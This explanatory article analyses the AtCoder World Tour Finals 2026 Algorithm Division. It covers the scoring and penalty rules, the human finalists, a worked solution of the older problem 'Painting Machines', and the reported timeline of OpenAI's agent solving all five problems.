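# The five Algorithm Division problems at the AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026 and how OpenAI's agent solved them

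## What was the Algorithm Division final, and how was it scored?

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve precisely stated problems within a time limit. AtCoder, a Japanese company, runs these contests online almost every week and holds an annual championship in Tokyo, the AtCoder World Tour Finals. In July 2026, the American company OpenAI entered an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through a task largely on its own, against the human finalists. The agent solved all five problems in the Algorithm Division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

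### The event and its two divisions

In the Algorithm Division, contestants work on several problems with exact answers, and a program earns points only if it finds the answer within a time limit. In the Heuristic Division, everyone works on one open-ended optimisation problem, such as planning routes for a fleet of delivery vans, and the program with the best score wins.

Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026), Heuristic finalists had two days to work on a single problem, with a break in submissions from 22:00 to 08:00. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. After the contest ended, AtCoder ran each finalist's last valid program on fresh inputs to determine the final ranking. The Algorithm Division has no such second stage. The judge accepts or rejects each program, and the ranking is final when time runs out.

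The Algorithm final took place on a Thursday in July 2026, probably the 9th. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that the Heuristic Division ended on a Wednesday night and that the Algorithm contest was held the next day and lasted seven hours. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm (Open Contest)* (2026), the page for a parallel public contest, gives the same length, 420 minutes. It also names maroonrk as the problem setter. maroonrk has run AtCoder's algorithm contests as an administrator since 2021 and confirmed creating the final's problems in AtCoder's announcements of November 2026.

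Twelve people qualified for each division. Invitations to the Algorithm Division, with flights and hotel paid, went to those with the most qualifying points from the 2025 AtCoder Grand Contests, the site's hardest regular series. First place in a contest earned 100 points, second 75, third 60, and so on down to one point for thirtieth. Finalists had to compete in person, and if one could not come, the next person in the ranking took their place. This seems to have happened twice, because the profiles in AtCoder's *【AWTF2026】Algorithm_English* (2026) omit the people ranked fifth and twelfth in the qualifying table and include those ranked thirteenth and fourteenth.

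Those profiles also suggest how hard finalists expect these problems to be. Kevin090228 of China hoped to get at least one problem accepted. The Hungarian finalist peti1234, who reports finishing fifth at an earlier World Tour Finals, said, "I will do my best to reach a positive score." Some of this is no doubt modesty, but even a very strong programmer could realistically score zero, because the rules give no credit for a partly working solution.

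### How the judge decides

A problem statement describes an input, specifies the output a program must produce from it, gives a few small worked samples, and states how large the input can get. The contestant writes a program and uploads the source code. AtCoder's automatic judge then runs the program on hidden tests, which are inputs that contestants cannot see. The submission passes only if the program prints the right answer on every test, each within fixed limits on running time and memory.

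Time and memory limits vary by problem. For scale, AtCoder allowed two seconds and 1,024 mebibytes of memory (about a gigabyte) for every task in a routine contest in June 2026 (AtCoder, 2026).

Problem setters choose the hidden tests to catch incorrect programs that look right. The tests include inputs of the largest permitted size, degenerate cases such as a list in which all the numbers are equal, and inputs aimed at mistakes the setters expect. A program that passes all these tests is very probably correct, but a flawed program can still be accepted if no test exposes the flaw. Contestants do not have to prove that their programs are correct. They may submit a program based on a pattern they cannot explain, and it earns full points if the pattern is real.

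The final used full feedback, meaning the judge ran each submission during the contest and contestants learned at once whether they had solved the problem. Some competitions withhold all or part of the result until the end, so a contestant may move on from a problem they wrongly believe they have solved. The verdict distinguished a wrong answer from a program that ran too long, but it did not reveal which input caused the failure. Contestants had to find the mistake themselves, and on a hard problem the whole approach could be wrong even if the code implemented it correctly.

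### Why running time matters

On most problems of this kind, a correct but slow method is easy to find, and the difficulty is in finding one that runs within the time limit.

Suppose the input is a list of 200,000 numbers, and the task is to count the pairs of equal numbers in it. The obvious program compares every number with every other: the first with the 199,999 that follow it, the second with the remaining 199,998, and so on to the end. That comes to

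200,000 × 199,999 ÷ 2 = 19,999,900,000

comparisons, or about 20 billion. A well-written program gets through somewhere between a hundred million and a billion simple steps per second. So this one would need 20 seconds at best and more than three minutes at worst, and with a limit of two seconds the judge would reject it, even though the answer it was working towards is right.

A program can instead go through the list once, keeping a tally of how often each value has come up. When it reaches a 7 after three earlier 7s, the new 7 forms three pairs, so the program adds three to its running total and raises the tally for 7 to four. It has the answer after 200,000 such steps, which take a few milliseconds in total.

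Programmers describe the difference by how the work grows with the length of the list, which they call *n*. The first method takes on the order of *n*² steps and the second on the order of *n*. If the list doubles, the first program takes four times as long and the second takes twice as long. Every submission runs on AtCoder's machines, so a contestant with a great deal of computing power can use it to search for a good program, but not to make the submitted program run faster.

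Experienced contestants therefore read the size limits in a problem statement as a hint. An upper bound of 200,000 almost certainly means that comparing every pair is too slow, while a bound of 20 suggests that trying an enormous number of combinations may be fine.

The slow method is still important for testing. It finishes instantly on a list of ten numbers, and it is so simple that its answers are easy to trust. Contestants often write such a brute-force program alongside their fast one, run both on thousands of small random inputs, and look for any case where the outputs differ. Doing this before submitting catches many errors that would otherwise lead to a penalty.

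### Points and penalty time

Each problem had a fixed point value, and contestants who solved it received all of its points. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), the official contest page, lists the values for 2026. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2025 Algorithm* (2025) lists those for 2025, when maroonrk also set the problems.

| | 2025 final | 2026 final |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 800 | 900 |
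| Problem B | 1,000 | 900 |
| Problem C | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Problem D | 1,400 | 2,500 |
| Problem E | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Total | 6,600 | 8,300 |
| Length | 300 minutes | 420 minutes |

Contestants know the point values from the start, so the values reflect expected rather than actual difficulty. In 2026, D and E together carried 5,000 of the 8,300 points, about 60 per cent, and each was worth more than the hardest problem of 2025. D alone was worth 2,500 points, 100 more than A and C combined. Finalists therefore had a difficult decision about whether to spend most of their seven hours on D. Solving it could put them ahead of a rival who had solved two easier problems, but failing would leave them very little time for anything else.

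AtCoder ranks contestants by total points. If two have the same total, the one with the lower penalty time comes first, and the formula is short:

penalty time = time taken to reach the current score + 5 minutes × number of incorrect attempts

A finalist whose last scoring solution came 180 minutes into the contest, and who made four incorrect attempts, has a penalty time of 180 + 4 × 5 = 200 minutes. A rival with the same points whose last scoring solution came at 195 minutes, with no incorrect attempts, has a penalty time of 195 minutes and finishes ahead.

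Only the last scoring solution sets the clock. Whether our finalist solved the first problem after ten minutes or after a hundred makes no difference, as long as the last one came at 180. (The ICPC, the best-known contest for university teams, does this differently and adds up the times of all the solved problems, so that early solutions count as well.)

Penalty time also does not reduce a contestant's points. A contestant with 2,500 points and fifty incorrect attempts still ranks above one with 2,400 points and none. Anyone stuck on D or E with hours to go could therefore submit a doubtful program and get a reliable verdict on the idea, risking only a five-minute penalty that would matter in a tie. The rule suits competitors that can write plausible programs quickly, which an AI agent can do better than a person.

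### The exhibition match, the prizes and the sponsor

AtCoder announced that the contest would include an exhibition match called "Human vs. AI", with an AI agent from OpenAI taking part. The brief announcement set no conditions on the agent's entry, such as a limit on its computing power or on how many copies of a model could work at the same time. The agent and the human contestants had the same problems, time limit and scoring, but that does not make the match a comparison at equal resources.

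The ordinary prizes were 1,000,000 yen for first place (twice the 2025 amount), 300,000 for second and 100,000 for third. AtCoder also offered a Humanity Prevails Award of 600,000 yen to the participant who "defeats the AI and achieves first place". A finalist who beat the agent but finished second to another human would not have received it. The wording suggests that AtCoder meant to rank the humans separately for the ordinary prizes, because in a combined ranking anyone who came first would already have beaten the agent, and the requirement to defeat the AI would have been redundant.

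The award's name comes from the 2025 finals, where OpenAI entered a model in the Heuristic Division and the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, who competes as Psyho, narrowly beat it after ten hours. "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)", Dębiak wrote afterwards. According to Understanding AI, the Algorithm Division had no such contest that year because OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in it. In 2026 AtCoder held a match between humans and AI in both divisions and offered the same award in each. OpenAI's system had already beaten the Heuristic finalists by the time the Algorithm contest began. Nobody won either award, and at the closing ceremony the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards instead.

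OpenAI both sponsored the event and competed in it. *AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025 Heuristic Announcement* (atcoder_official, 2025) had named the company as a sponsor a year earlier. On 29 June 2026, AtCoder posted a notice about selling its users' submissions to AI companies, and in August it opened a waiting list for datasets meant for training and evaluating AI. The format left little room for these ties to affect the result, because AtCoder's own administrator wrote the problems and an automatic judge with hidden tests decided which programs passed. A sponsor could gain an unfair advantage only by seeing the problems or tests in advance, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did.

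People who had not qualified could attempt the same problems in the open contest, with the same length, point values and penalty rule. The open contest was unrated, and AtCoder hid its standings until it ended, presumably so that finalists could not use them to judge which problems they could solve.

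## What were the five problems, and why were D and E rated exceptionally difficult?

Searches did not find the names of the five problems, what they asked, their limits or their solutions. AtCoder's pages for the final and for the open contest list the problems only by letter, A to E, with a point value for each. The searches also found no task page, no write-up by anyone who tried the problems and no editorial, which is a published explanation of the intended solution.

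The five problems are not secret, since the finalists and everyone who entered the open contest read them, and a copy may well be on a page that search engines do not index. But guessing their contents would be a mistake, because in contests of this kind a small change to a statement can make a manageable problem too hard for any contestant.

The remaining evidence is indirect. People who know AtCoder's finals have described the style of the problems, the setter fixed the point values in advance, and two well-informed observers gave their opinions of D and E. Working through an older AtCoder problem in full can show what that style means in practice.

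### The style of an AtCoder final

The Decoder reports that Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho), who won the Heuristic Division in 2025, described the problems in AtCoder's Algorithm finals as extremely heavy on thinking and relatively easy to implement. In much of competitive programming, implementation, or turning a method into working code, is a large part of the job. A problem may have a fairly obvious solution that takes 200 lines and a dozen special cases, and the contestant who codes it without a mistake wins. On the kind of problem Dębiak described, a contestant might spend two hours working on paper and then write the program in ten minutes.

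Several finalists like this kind of problem. AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026) includes questionnaire answers from nine of the twelve. ksun48 of Canada, who came second in the qualifying table, enjoys "problems that contain some hidden structure or meaning". tour1st of China, the best human in the final, wants interesting observations and not too much tedium, and turmax prefers a short statement with a natural question. Nachia of Japan instead likes to speed up a solution by designing data structures (ways of storing information so that a program can look it up or change it quickly), which usually means more code.

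The questionnaire also gives some idea of how hard these finals were before 2026. The top qualifier was tourist (Gennady Korotkevich of Belarus), whom three other finalists named as a competitor they respect. Asked for the most challenging problem ever solved, tourist named "Adjacent Xor Game" from AtCoder's own 2022 finals, and hoped that the 2026 final would provide a new answer. So if D and E were unusually hard for an AtCoder final, they exceeded a standard that was already close to the highest in the sport.

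### A worked example: Painting Machines

The Japanese finalist noimi named "Painting Machines", problem C of AtCoder Grand Contest 023, as a favourite. It was not in the 2026 final and is surely far easier than D or E, but a newcomer can follow the whole solution, which takes a lot of thought and very little code.

N white squares stand in a row, numbered from 1 to N. There are N − 1 machines, and machine *i* paints squares *i* and *i* + 1 black. Painting a square a second time changes nothing. Someone runs all the machines, one at a time, in some order, and notes how many have run when the last white square turns black. The task is to add up this count over every possible order of the machines. N can be as large as a million.

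With four squares there are three machines and six orders, few enough to check by hand. The middle columns of this table show which squares are black at each stage.

| Order of machines | After one | After two | After three | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | all | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 2 | all | all | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | all | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 | all | 3 |
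| 3, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | all | all | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | all | 3 |

The last column adds up to 16 (3 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 3), so a correct program must print 16 when N is 4.

A computer can do the same for larger N, but the number of orders quickly becomes too large to check. Ten machines can run in 10! orders (ten factorial, or 1 × 2 × 3 × … × 10), which is 3,628,800 and easy for a computer to check. Twenty machines can run in about 2.4 quintillion orders, which would take 77 years to check at a billion per second, and the problem allows up to 999,999 machines.

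#### From orders to sets

Whether the whole row is black after the first *k* machines have run depends only on which machines they are, not on their order. In the table, the orders 1, 3, 2 and 3, 1, 2 both finish after two machines because both begin with machines 1 and 3.

So a contestant only needs to find how many orders have finished by time *k*, for each *k*, rather than how long each order takes. This can be done by counting sets of machines.

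Twenty machines have 2.4 quintillion orders but only 1,048,576 sets, which a program can go through in milliseconds. That is still far from enough, because each extra machine doubles the number of sets, and trying every set becomes too slow at around thirty machines.

#### Which sets paint the whole row?

Only machine 1 reaches square 1, and only machine N − 1 reaches square N, so a set that paints everything must contain both. Two machines reach each of the other squares. Square 5, for instance, stays white only if machines 4 and 5 are both missing. A set therefore paints the whole row exactly when it contains the first and last machines and never leaves out two neighbouring machines.

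Now imagine walking along the chosen machines, from machine 1 up to machine N − 1. Since no two neighbours are missing, each step goes either to the very next machine or over a single missing one, so its length is 1 or 2. With *k* machines there are *k* − 1 steps, and together they must cover a distance of N − 2. If all of them had length 1, they would cover only *k* − 1. Each step of length 2 adds one more to that distance, so the number of long steps must be

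(N − 2) − (*k* − 1) = N − 1 − *k*

This is also the number of machines left out, as it should be, since each long step passes over exactly one of them.

The only remaining choice is which of the *k* − 1 steps are long. The number of sets of *k* machines that paint the whole row is therefore C(*k* − 1, N − 1 − *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things out of *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*.

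For example, with seven squares there are six machines. If *k* is 4, three steps must lead from machine 1 to machine 6, a distance of 5, so two steps have length 2 and one has length 1. The short step can come last, in the middle or first, which gives the sets {1, 3, 5, 6}, {1, 3, 4, 6} and {1, 2, 4, 6}. The formula also gives C(3, 2) = 3.

#### From sets back to orders

Each of these sets stands for many orders. Its *k* machines can run in any of *k*! sequences, and the N − 1 − *k* machines left over can follow in any of (N − 1 − *k*)! sequences. If F(*k*) is the number of orders that have finished after *k* machines, then

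F(*k*) = C(*k* − 1, N − 1 − *k*) × *k*! × (N − 1 − *k*)!

For four squares this gives (0! counts as 1)

F(1) = C(0, 2) × 1! × 2! = 0

F(2) = C(1, 1) × 2! × 1! = 2

F(3) = C(2, 0) × 3! × 0! = 6

F(3) includes the two orders that already finished after two machines, so 6 − 2 = 4 orders finish with the third. The required sum is 2 × 2 + 3 × 4 = 16, which matches the table.

The subtraction is easy to forget. A contestant who only multiplied each F(*k*) by *k* would get 2 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 22, and might find the formula convincing enough to submit. A brute-force program would quickly expose the mistake by printing 16 for the same input.

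Seven squares would be tedious to check by hand, since there are 720 orders, but the formula needs only three lines. (With fewer than four machines, no order can have finished.)

| *k* | Sets that paint the row | Orders finished by *k* | Orders finishing exactly at *k* | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 144 | 144 | 576 |
| 5 | 4 | 480 | 336 | 1,680 |
| 6 | 1 | 720 | 240 | 1,440 |

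The sum for seven squares is 3,696.

#### Making it fast

Written out in factorials, C(*k* − 1, N − 1 − *k*) is (*k* − 1)! divided by both (N − 1 − *k*)! and (2*k* − N)!. The (N − 1 − *k*)! then cancels against the last factor of F(*k*), which leaves

F(*k*) = *k*! × (*k* − 1)! ÷ (2*k* − N)!

as long as 2*k* is at least N. If 2*k* is smaller than N, F(*k*) is zero. There is a simple reason for this. Each machine paints two squares, so *k* machines apply 2*k* coats of paint. If that is less than N, there is not enough paint to go round. If it is more, and every square is black, then exactly 2*k* − N squares have had a second coat.

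The formula turns a hopeless amount of work into a small one:

| Squares | Orders to check | Sets to check | Values of *k* to put into the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 11 | 3,628,800 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 21 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 31 | about 2.7 × 10³² | 1,073,741,824 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | a number with over 5.5 million digits | a number with about 300,000 digits | 999,999 |

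For a million squares, the sum has more than five and a half million digits, so the required answer is only its remainder when divided by 1,000,000,007, a prime. A program can take the remainder after every addition, subtraction and multiplication, which keeps its numbers small.

To divide by a number, the program multiplies by that number's partner. If the prime is 7, for example, the partner of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, so multiplying by 5 undoes multiplying by 3. To divide 6 by 3, the program calculates 6 × 5 = 30, which leaves a remainder of 2, the right answer. Every number that is not a multiple of the prime has a partner, and there is a quick standard way to find it.

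The finished program makes a table of the factorials up to (N − 1)!, using one multiplication for each, and a second table of their partners. Then it goes through the values of *k* once and adds up the contributions. This takes on the order of N simple steps, a few million for the largest input, and runs in a small fraction of a second in a fast language. The code is about twenty lines long.

#### Where the difficulty lies

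A first-year computer science student could understand all of those twenty lines. The hard part is to invert the question and then to see the walk with steps of 1 and 2. A contestant who has realised that only sets matter, but has not worked out how to count them, can write a program that handles about thirty squares, but the judge will test it on a million.

A strong contestant would solve "Painting Machines" quickly, because both ideas appear in many other counting problems. The problems noimi described enjoying take many steps and mix "typical and ad hoc elements". Typical elements are ideas contestants know from practice, while ad hoc elements are ones they have to invent on the spot. A problem worth 2,500 points presumably needs a longer chain of ideas, or at least one idea that contestants couldn't have learned from earlier problems, but we can't tell which without the statements and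 solutions of D and E.

"Painting Machines" would be easy if its wording were slightly different. If the task were only to find the smallest possible count, the answer would be half of N, rounded up. If it were to find the largest, the answer would be N − 1, because someone could always leave machine 1 until last.

If each machine instead painted three squares in a row, the same reasoning would work up to a point. But a step could now have length 1, 2 or 3, so the number of suitable sets for each *k* would no longer be a single C(*a*, *b*) but a sum over all the possible numbers of steps of length 3. For a million squares, these sums have about 80 billion terms altogether, too many to compute within a limit of a few seconds, so a contestant would need another idea. Because changing one word of a problem statement can make a new idea necessary, a vague description of D or E, even an accurate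 one, would give readers little idea of how hard they were.

### What the setter expected

The point values are the setter's forecast of difficulty. In announcing the previous year's final, maroonrk (2025) wrote that the values "will be 800-1000-1400-1400-2000", and AtCoder published the 2026 values on a page that describes the match against OpenAI's agent as upcoming.

By this measure, maroonrk expected D and E to be much harder than anything in the 2025 final. Together they were worth 5,000 points, up from 3,400 in 2025, with the largest increase in D, from 1,400 to 2,500. The combined value of A, B and C rose only from 3,200 to 3,300.

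The contest also grew from five hours to seven. The first three problems were worth about as many points as before, so the extra time was probably mainly for D and E. The time grew faster than the total points, so the points available per hour fell from 1,320 in 2025 to 1,186 in 2026.

Comparing point values between the two finals is fairly reasonable because the same person set both, a year apart, but the values are still opinions about difficulty. A 2,500-point problem is not measurably 25 per cent harder than a 2,000-point one, and maroonrk may have become more generous with points since 2025. Setters also know the solution, which makes it hard to judge how long someone else will need to find it. Testers, who try the problems before the contest, can partly correct for this, and the 2025 final had three.

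The 2026 results give some reason for caution about the forecast. No human solved C or E, so tour1st's winning human score of 4,300 must have come from A, B and D (900 + 900 + 2,500). At least one finalist therefore solved D, worth 2,500 points, while none of the twelve solved C, worth 1,500.

C may have been much harder than maroonrk thought, or the finalists may not have given it enough time. D was worth 1,000 points more, so a finalist who had solved A and B might reasonably have chosen D over C. Because point values influence which problems contestants attempt, the number of people who solved a problem is a poor check on its point value. OpenAI's agent had little trouble with C, which fits the second explanation slightly better, although a problem can be easy for a language model and hard for a person.

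Understanding AI reports that the agent solved two problems that none of the twelve humans could solve. These were C and E, although D and E were the two with the reputation for difficulty.

The open contest's results may also be little use for judging how hard the problems were for humans, because participants may have been allowed to use AI. In 2025, maroonrk's announcement placed no restrictions on AI use in the public contest. If the same rule applied in 2026, the results would not separate people's ability from that of their software.

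### What Dębiak and Minaiev thought

Dębiak, who posted about the final on X during the contest, considered D and E unusually hard even by AtCoder's standards. He has competed at the World Tour Finals and had no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, whose model he had beaten the year before. But he won his title in the Heuristic Division and was not one of the twelve people trying to solve D and E that day, so he may have judged them partly by their point values and how long they stayed unsolved.

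The other opinion comes from Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who now works on reasoning models at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he said on the final's livestream that D and E were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen.

This goes further than Dębiak's remark, and Minaiev had firmer evidence for it. His team had tested the system on earlier competitions, where it typically solved every problem in under an hour. In the final it handled A, B and C in much the same way but got stuck on D and E, which gives a rough comparison between the old problems and the new ones. As far as is known, he did not list the earlier competitions, so they may have included AtCoder's previous finals or only easier contests. If the tests left out the hardest old problems, "harder than any we have seen" would be a weaker claim than it sounds.

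Another possible weakness is that solutions to many old contest problems are public, and a language model may have learned from some of them in training. Old problems would then seem easier than they really were, and any new problem would seem hard by comparison. But A, B and C were also new, and the system had no more trouble with them than with the old problems, which counts against this explanation.

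Minaiev also had an interest in the answer. His company's agent had not yet solved E when he spoke, and it was more comfortable to say that the problem was exceptionally hard than that the system was weaker than expected. If the agent later solved E, his remark would make the success look greater. But he admitted in the same appearance that he had expected the system to solve everything and that the day had surprised him, which people don't usually say when they are only trying to make their product look good.

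His opinion and Dębiak's agree with the point values, but the three are not independent. Both men could see that D and E were worth 2,500 points each, and both were following the contest while the agent struggled. Only the point values, which were a forecast of difficulty, cannot have been influenced by the contest, and the forecast for C does not match the humans' results.

The case for calling E exceptionally difficult is stronger than the case for D. E had the joint highest point value, none of the twelve finalists solved it in seven hours, and it was the last problem the agent solved. D was also very hard. It had the same point value and took the agent a long time, but at least one person solved it during the contest.

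## In what order, and when, did OpenAI's agent solve them?

The agent solved A, B and C early in the contest, D after about three hours, and E last. The exact solve times, the order among A, B and C, and the number of incorrect attempts are unknown because searches did not find the official standings or the agent's list of submissions.

| Problem | When the agent solved it | Precision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
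| A | Within two hours, probably within one | Approximate | The Decoder |
| B | Within two hours, probably within one | Approximate | The Decoder |
| C | Within two hours, probably within one | Approximate | The Decoder |
| D | After about three hours | Approximate | The Decoder |
| E | After D, and before the seven hours ran out | Unknown | The Decoder, Understanding AI |

The two-hour and three-hour figures come from Dębiak's posts on X. He also posted an image of the standings, so he probably took the results from the official table. But his figures are round numbers, and the agent could easily have solved D ten minutes before or after the three-hour mark.

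### The first two hours

The estimate that the agent solved A, B and C in under an hour is based on The Decoder's report that it handled them much as it had handled the problems in the team's earlier tests. It is more certain that the agent solved them within two hours, because only D and E were left by then.

The order among the three made no difference to the ranking, since only the last scoring solution sets a contestant's time. It would be useful to know when the agent solved C, because no human solved it. If the agent needed only ten minutes, C probably suited a language model much better than a person, but the case for that would be weaker if it needed nearly an hour.

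A, B and C gave the agent 3,300 points. No finalist had solved more than one problem after two hours, so none could have had more than 2,500 points, the value of D or E. The agent was therefore in the lead, but if it had solved nothing more, tour1st would have beaten it by 1,000 points and won the Humanity Prevails Award.

### The rejected submissions on D and E

By the two-hour mark the agent had also made several unsuccessful attempts at D and E. These were almost certainly programs that the judge rejected, because an outside observer could not have seen anything the agent tried privately. Neither the total number of attempts nor the number at each problem is known.

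A rejected submission shows that the agent had written a complete program, but not how close it was to a solution. The agent may have had the right idea for D early and spent an hour correcting a detail, or it may have discarded several unrelated ideas before finding one that worked.

The rejections also do not show that the agent submitted its programs without testing them. In OpenAI's entry in the 2025 ICPC world finals, GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems, and an experimental model solved the last and hardest after nine submissions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky had confirmed that the system could run code. So a system that can test its programs may still submit wrong ones repeatedly when a problem is hard enough. A brute-force program can check the answers only on small inputs, so it will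 miss a mistake that appears only on large or specially constructed ones.

The penalty for an incorrect attempt is also much smaller at AtCoder than at the ICPC, which adds twenty minutes for each one if the team eventually solves the problem. If the ninth submission in 2025 was the one that passed, the eight before it added 160 minutes under the ICPC's rules and would have added 40 under AtCoder's.

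Full feedback probably helped the agent more than the low penalty did. The agent learned within the first two hours that its programs for D and E were wrong, with at least five hours left to find better ones. Without those verdicts, it might have stopped working on one of the problems too early. The finalists benefited from the same rule, but they had to write each new program themselves, and time spent on one problem left less for the others.

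### D, after about three hours

Solving D raised the agent's score from 3,300 to 5,800, which was 1,500 more than the best human's final score. With about four hours left, the agent already had enough points to win.

A human comeback was already unlikely at that point. To pass 5,800 points, a finalist would have needed to solve D, E and at least one other problem. Solving A, B, C and either D or E, the two hardest, would only have tied that score, with penalty time as the tiebreaker. An hour earlier, no finalist had solved more than one problem.

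The third hour was the last realistic chance for a human to take the lead. Until the agent solved D, a finalist who had solved D and either A or B would have led it by 3,400 points to 3,300. There is no report that any finalist was ahead at that point.

### E, at an unknown time

The best clue to when the agent solved E is that it did so shortly after Minaiev left the livestream, but The Decoder does not report when that was. The agent could therefore have solved E at any point in the roughly four hours between the solution of D and the end of the contest.

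The agent certainly solved E. Understanding AI also reports that it solved all five problems during the seven hours. In a November 2026 announcement on AtCoder's site, the problem setter, maroonrk, wrote that seeing AI solve every problem was a shock, though one maroonrk had expected eventually.

A headline on one news aggregator says that the agent reached the full score in six hours. This is possible, but without the standings there is no way to confirm it. The headline may also have given the penalty time instead of the time at which the agent solved E. With twelve incorrect attempts, for example, an agent that finished after five hours would have a penalty time of six:

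300 + 12 × 5 = 360 minutes

If the agent did solve E after six hours, it would have finished with four problems and 5,800 points under the five-hour limit of the 2025 final. It would still have won, assuming that the humans did no better with less time.

The agent's actual penalty time is unknown, but it could not have changed the result, because the agent finished 4,000 points ahead.

### Is the agent still either quick or helpless?

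The agent had not solved D or E after two hours, but it earned more than half of its points after that. Dębiak concluded from the contest that AI no longer either finds a correct solution quickly or is completely helpless. Under that old pattern, an observer at the two-hour mark would have expected D and E to stay unsolved, the agent to finish with 3,300 points, and a human to win.

The agent submitted failed programs for both D and E within the first two hours, so its later successes weren't quick solutions after a late start, which would have fit the old pattern. It solved D around the three-hour mark, after working on it, possibly with interruptions, for at least about an hour. The gap between the first failure and the solution was longer for E, at more than four hours if the six-hour figure is right.

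The timeline therefore supports Dębiak as far as the whole system is concerned. It does not show whether the agent followed one line of thought for hours or made many short attempts until one worked, because both would look the same from the outside.

The change was also probably not new in July 2026. The ICPC problem that took nine submissions in 2025 already looks like repeated failure followed by success, although the number of submissions does not show how long the model needed. No human solved that problem, as with E. Dębiak may have been thinking of longer struggles, or of AtCoder's problems in particular. OpenAI had no entry in the 2025 Algorithm final, so its 2026 performance cannot be compared with one from the year before.

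The team would have learned little from its own tests about how the system copes when it is stuck, because at its usual pace it rarely had to recover from a long series of failures. That may be part of why the day surprised Minaiev.

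## How did the twelve human finalists do on the same problems?

A Chinese programmer who competes as tour1st had the best human score, 4,300 points, from solving A, B and D. No human solved C or E. Without the official standings, the other eleven finalists' scores are unknown, as are all twelve finalists' solve times and incorrect attempts.

### The finalists

The table is based on AtCoder's profiles. AtCoder's rating measures a contestant's skill and goes up or down after each rated contest, depending on how they did against the other contestants. The qualifying points come from the 2025 Grand Contests.

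| Finalist | Country | Rating | Qualifying place | Qualifying points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tourist | Belarus | 3797 | 1 | 277 |
| ksun48 | Canada | 3670 | 2 | 266 |
| liuhengxi | China | 3285 | 3 | 205 |
| Kevin090228 | China | 3019 | 4 | 185 |
| ecnerwala | United States | 3619 | 6 | 173 |
| jiangly | China | 3607 | 7 | 129 |
| tour1st | China | 3381 | 8 (tied) | 114 |
| turmax | "Other" | 3370 | 8 (tied) | 114 |
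| noimi | Japan | 3177 | 8 (tied) | 114 |
| gblaasnicse | China | 3162 | 11 | 107 |
| Nachia | Japan | 3239 | 13 | 98 |
| peti1234 | Hungary | 3235 | 14 | 89 |

The finalists tourist and tour1st are different people. The favourite was tourist, who led the field in both rating and qualifying points. The runner-up to OpenAI's agent was tour1st, whose name has a 1 in place of the i and whose rating was 416 points lower. The "1st" is part of the name, not a placing. The name may be a tribute, since tour1st was one of the three finalists who named tourist as a competitor they respect.

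tour1st was not an obvious candidate to lead the humans, since four finalists had higher ratings and six had more qualifying points. AtCoder's world ranking from April 2026 did place tour1st seventh, though, after only 19 rated contests, and the 2026 final was tour1st's second in a row. The ranking lists MIT as tour1st's affiliation and 2005 as the year of birth.

The same ranking has ecnerwala fifth, jiangly sixth and turmax tenth. tourist and ksun48 are rated higher than all three, so they were almost certainly in the top four. That would put six of the world's ten highest-rated active contestants in the final.

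The rest of the top ten were missing because qualification depended on results in a small number of contests over the year, and ratings counted only to break a tie for twelfth place. Kevin090228 qualified fourth with the lowest rating of the twelve. noimi earned 100 of their 114 points by winning the last Grand Contest of the year, and wrote that they had "just barely managed to make it in". Nachia and peti1234 were the two replacements.

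The agent did not face every human who might have won, because zhoukangyang, who came first in one of the two previous finals and second in the other, did not qualify. It did face ecnerwala, who won the 2024 final.

### How tour1st reached 4,300 points

The Decoder gives tour1st's score but not the problems behind it. The point values on AtCoder's contest page are enough to work them out.

Solving both D and E would already give 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 points, which is too many. Solving neither would give at most 900 + 900 + 1,500 = 3,300, which is too few. So tour1st solved exactly one of them, and the other 1,800 points came from A, B and C. C cannot have been part of that, because it would leave 300 points to find and no problem is worth 300. That leaves

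900 + 900 + 2,500 = 4,300

with A, B and either D or E. No human solved E, so the third problem was D.

The agent and tour1st scored the same on the three problems they both solved, so the agent's 4,000-point lead over tour1st equals the combined value of C and E.

The other eleven finalists solved no additional problems. A team credited with every problem that any of the twelve solved would also have scored 4,300, though twelve people who actually worked together might have done better. A larger human field of the same standard might therefore not have come much closer to the agent's score, although it would have had more chances of someone finding the idea for C.

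### The other eleven scores

Since no human solved C or E, every finalist's total must come from A, B and D, and there are only six possibilities.

| Problems solved | Total | Points behind the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8,300 |
| A or B | 900 | 7,400 |
| A and B | 1,800 | 6,500 |
| D | 2,500 | 5,800 |
| D, and A or B | 3,400 | 4,900 |
| A, B and D | 4,300 | 4,000 |

There were twelve finalists and only six possible totals, so some finalists must have tied on points. One or more may have matched tour1st's 4,300 and lost only on penalty time. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that tour1st was the only human to solve D, or that tourist and the other favourites did badly. It is also unknown whether Kevin090228 and peti1234 met their goals of one solved problem and a positive score.

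A ranking like this also depends heavily on one problem. A finalist who had solved A and B and was twenty minutes short of a working program for D would have finished with 1,800 points, 2,500 fewer than someone who completed it in time. Such luck tends to even out over a year of contests, so a rating is a better guide to skill than one final. tour1st's result is no evidence that tour1st is a stronger programmer than tourist.

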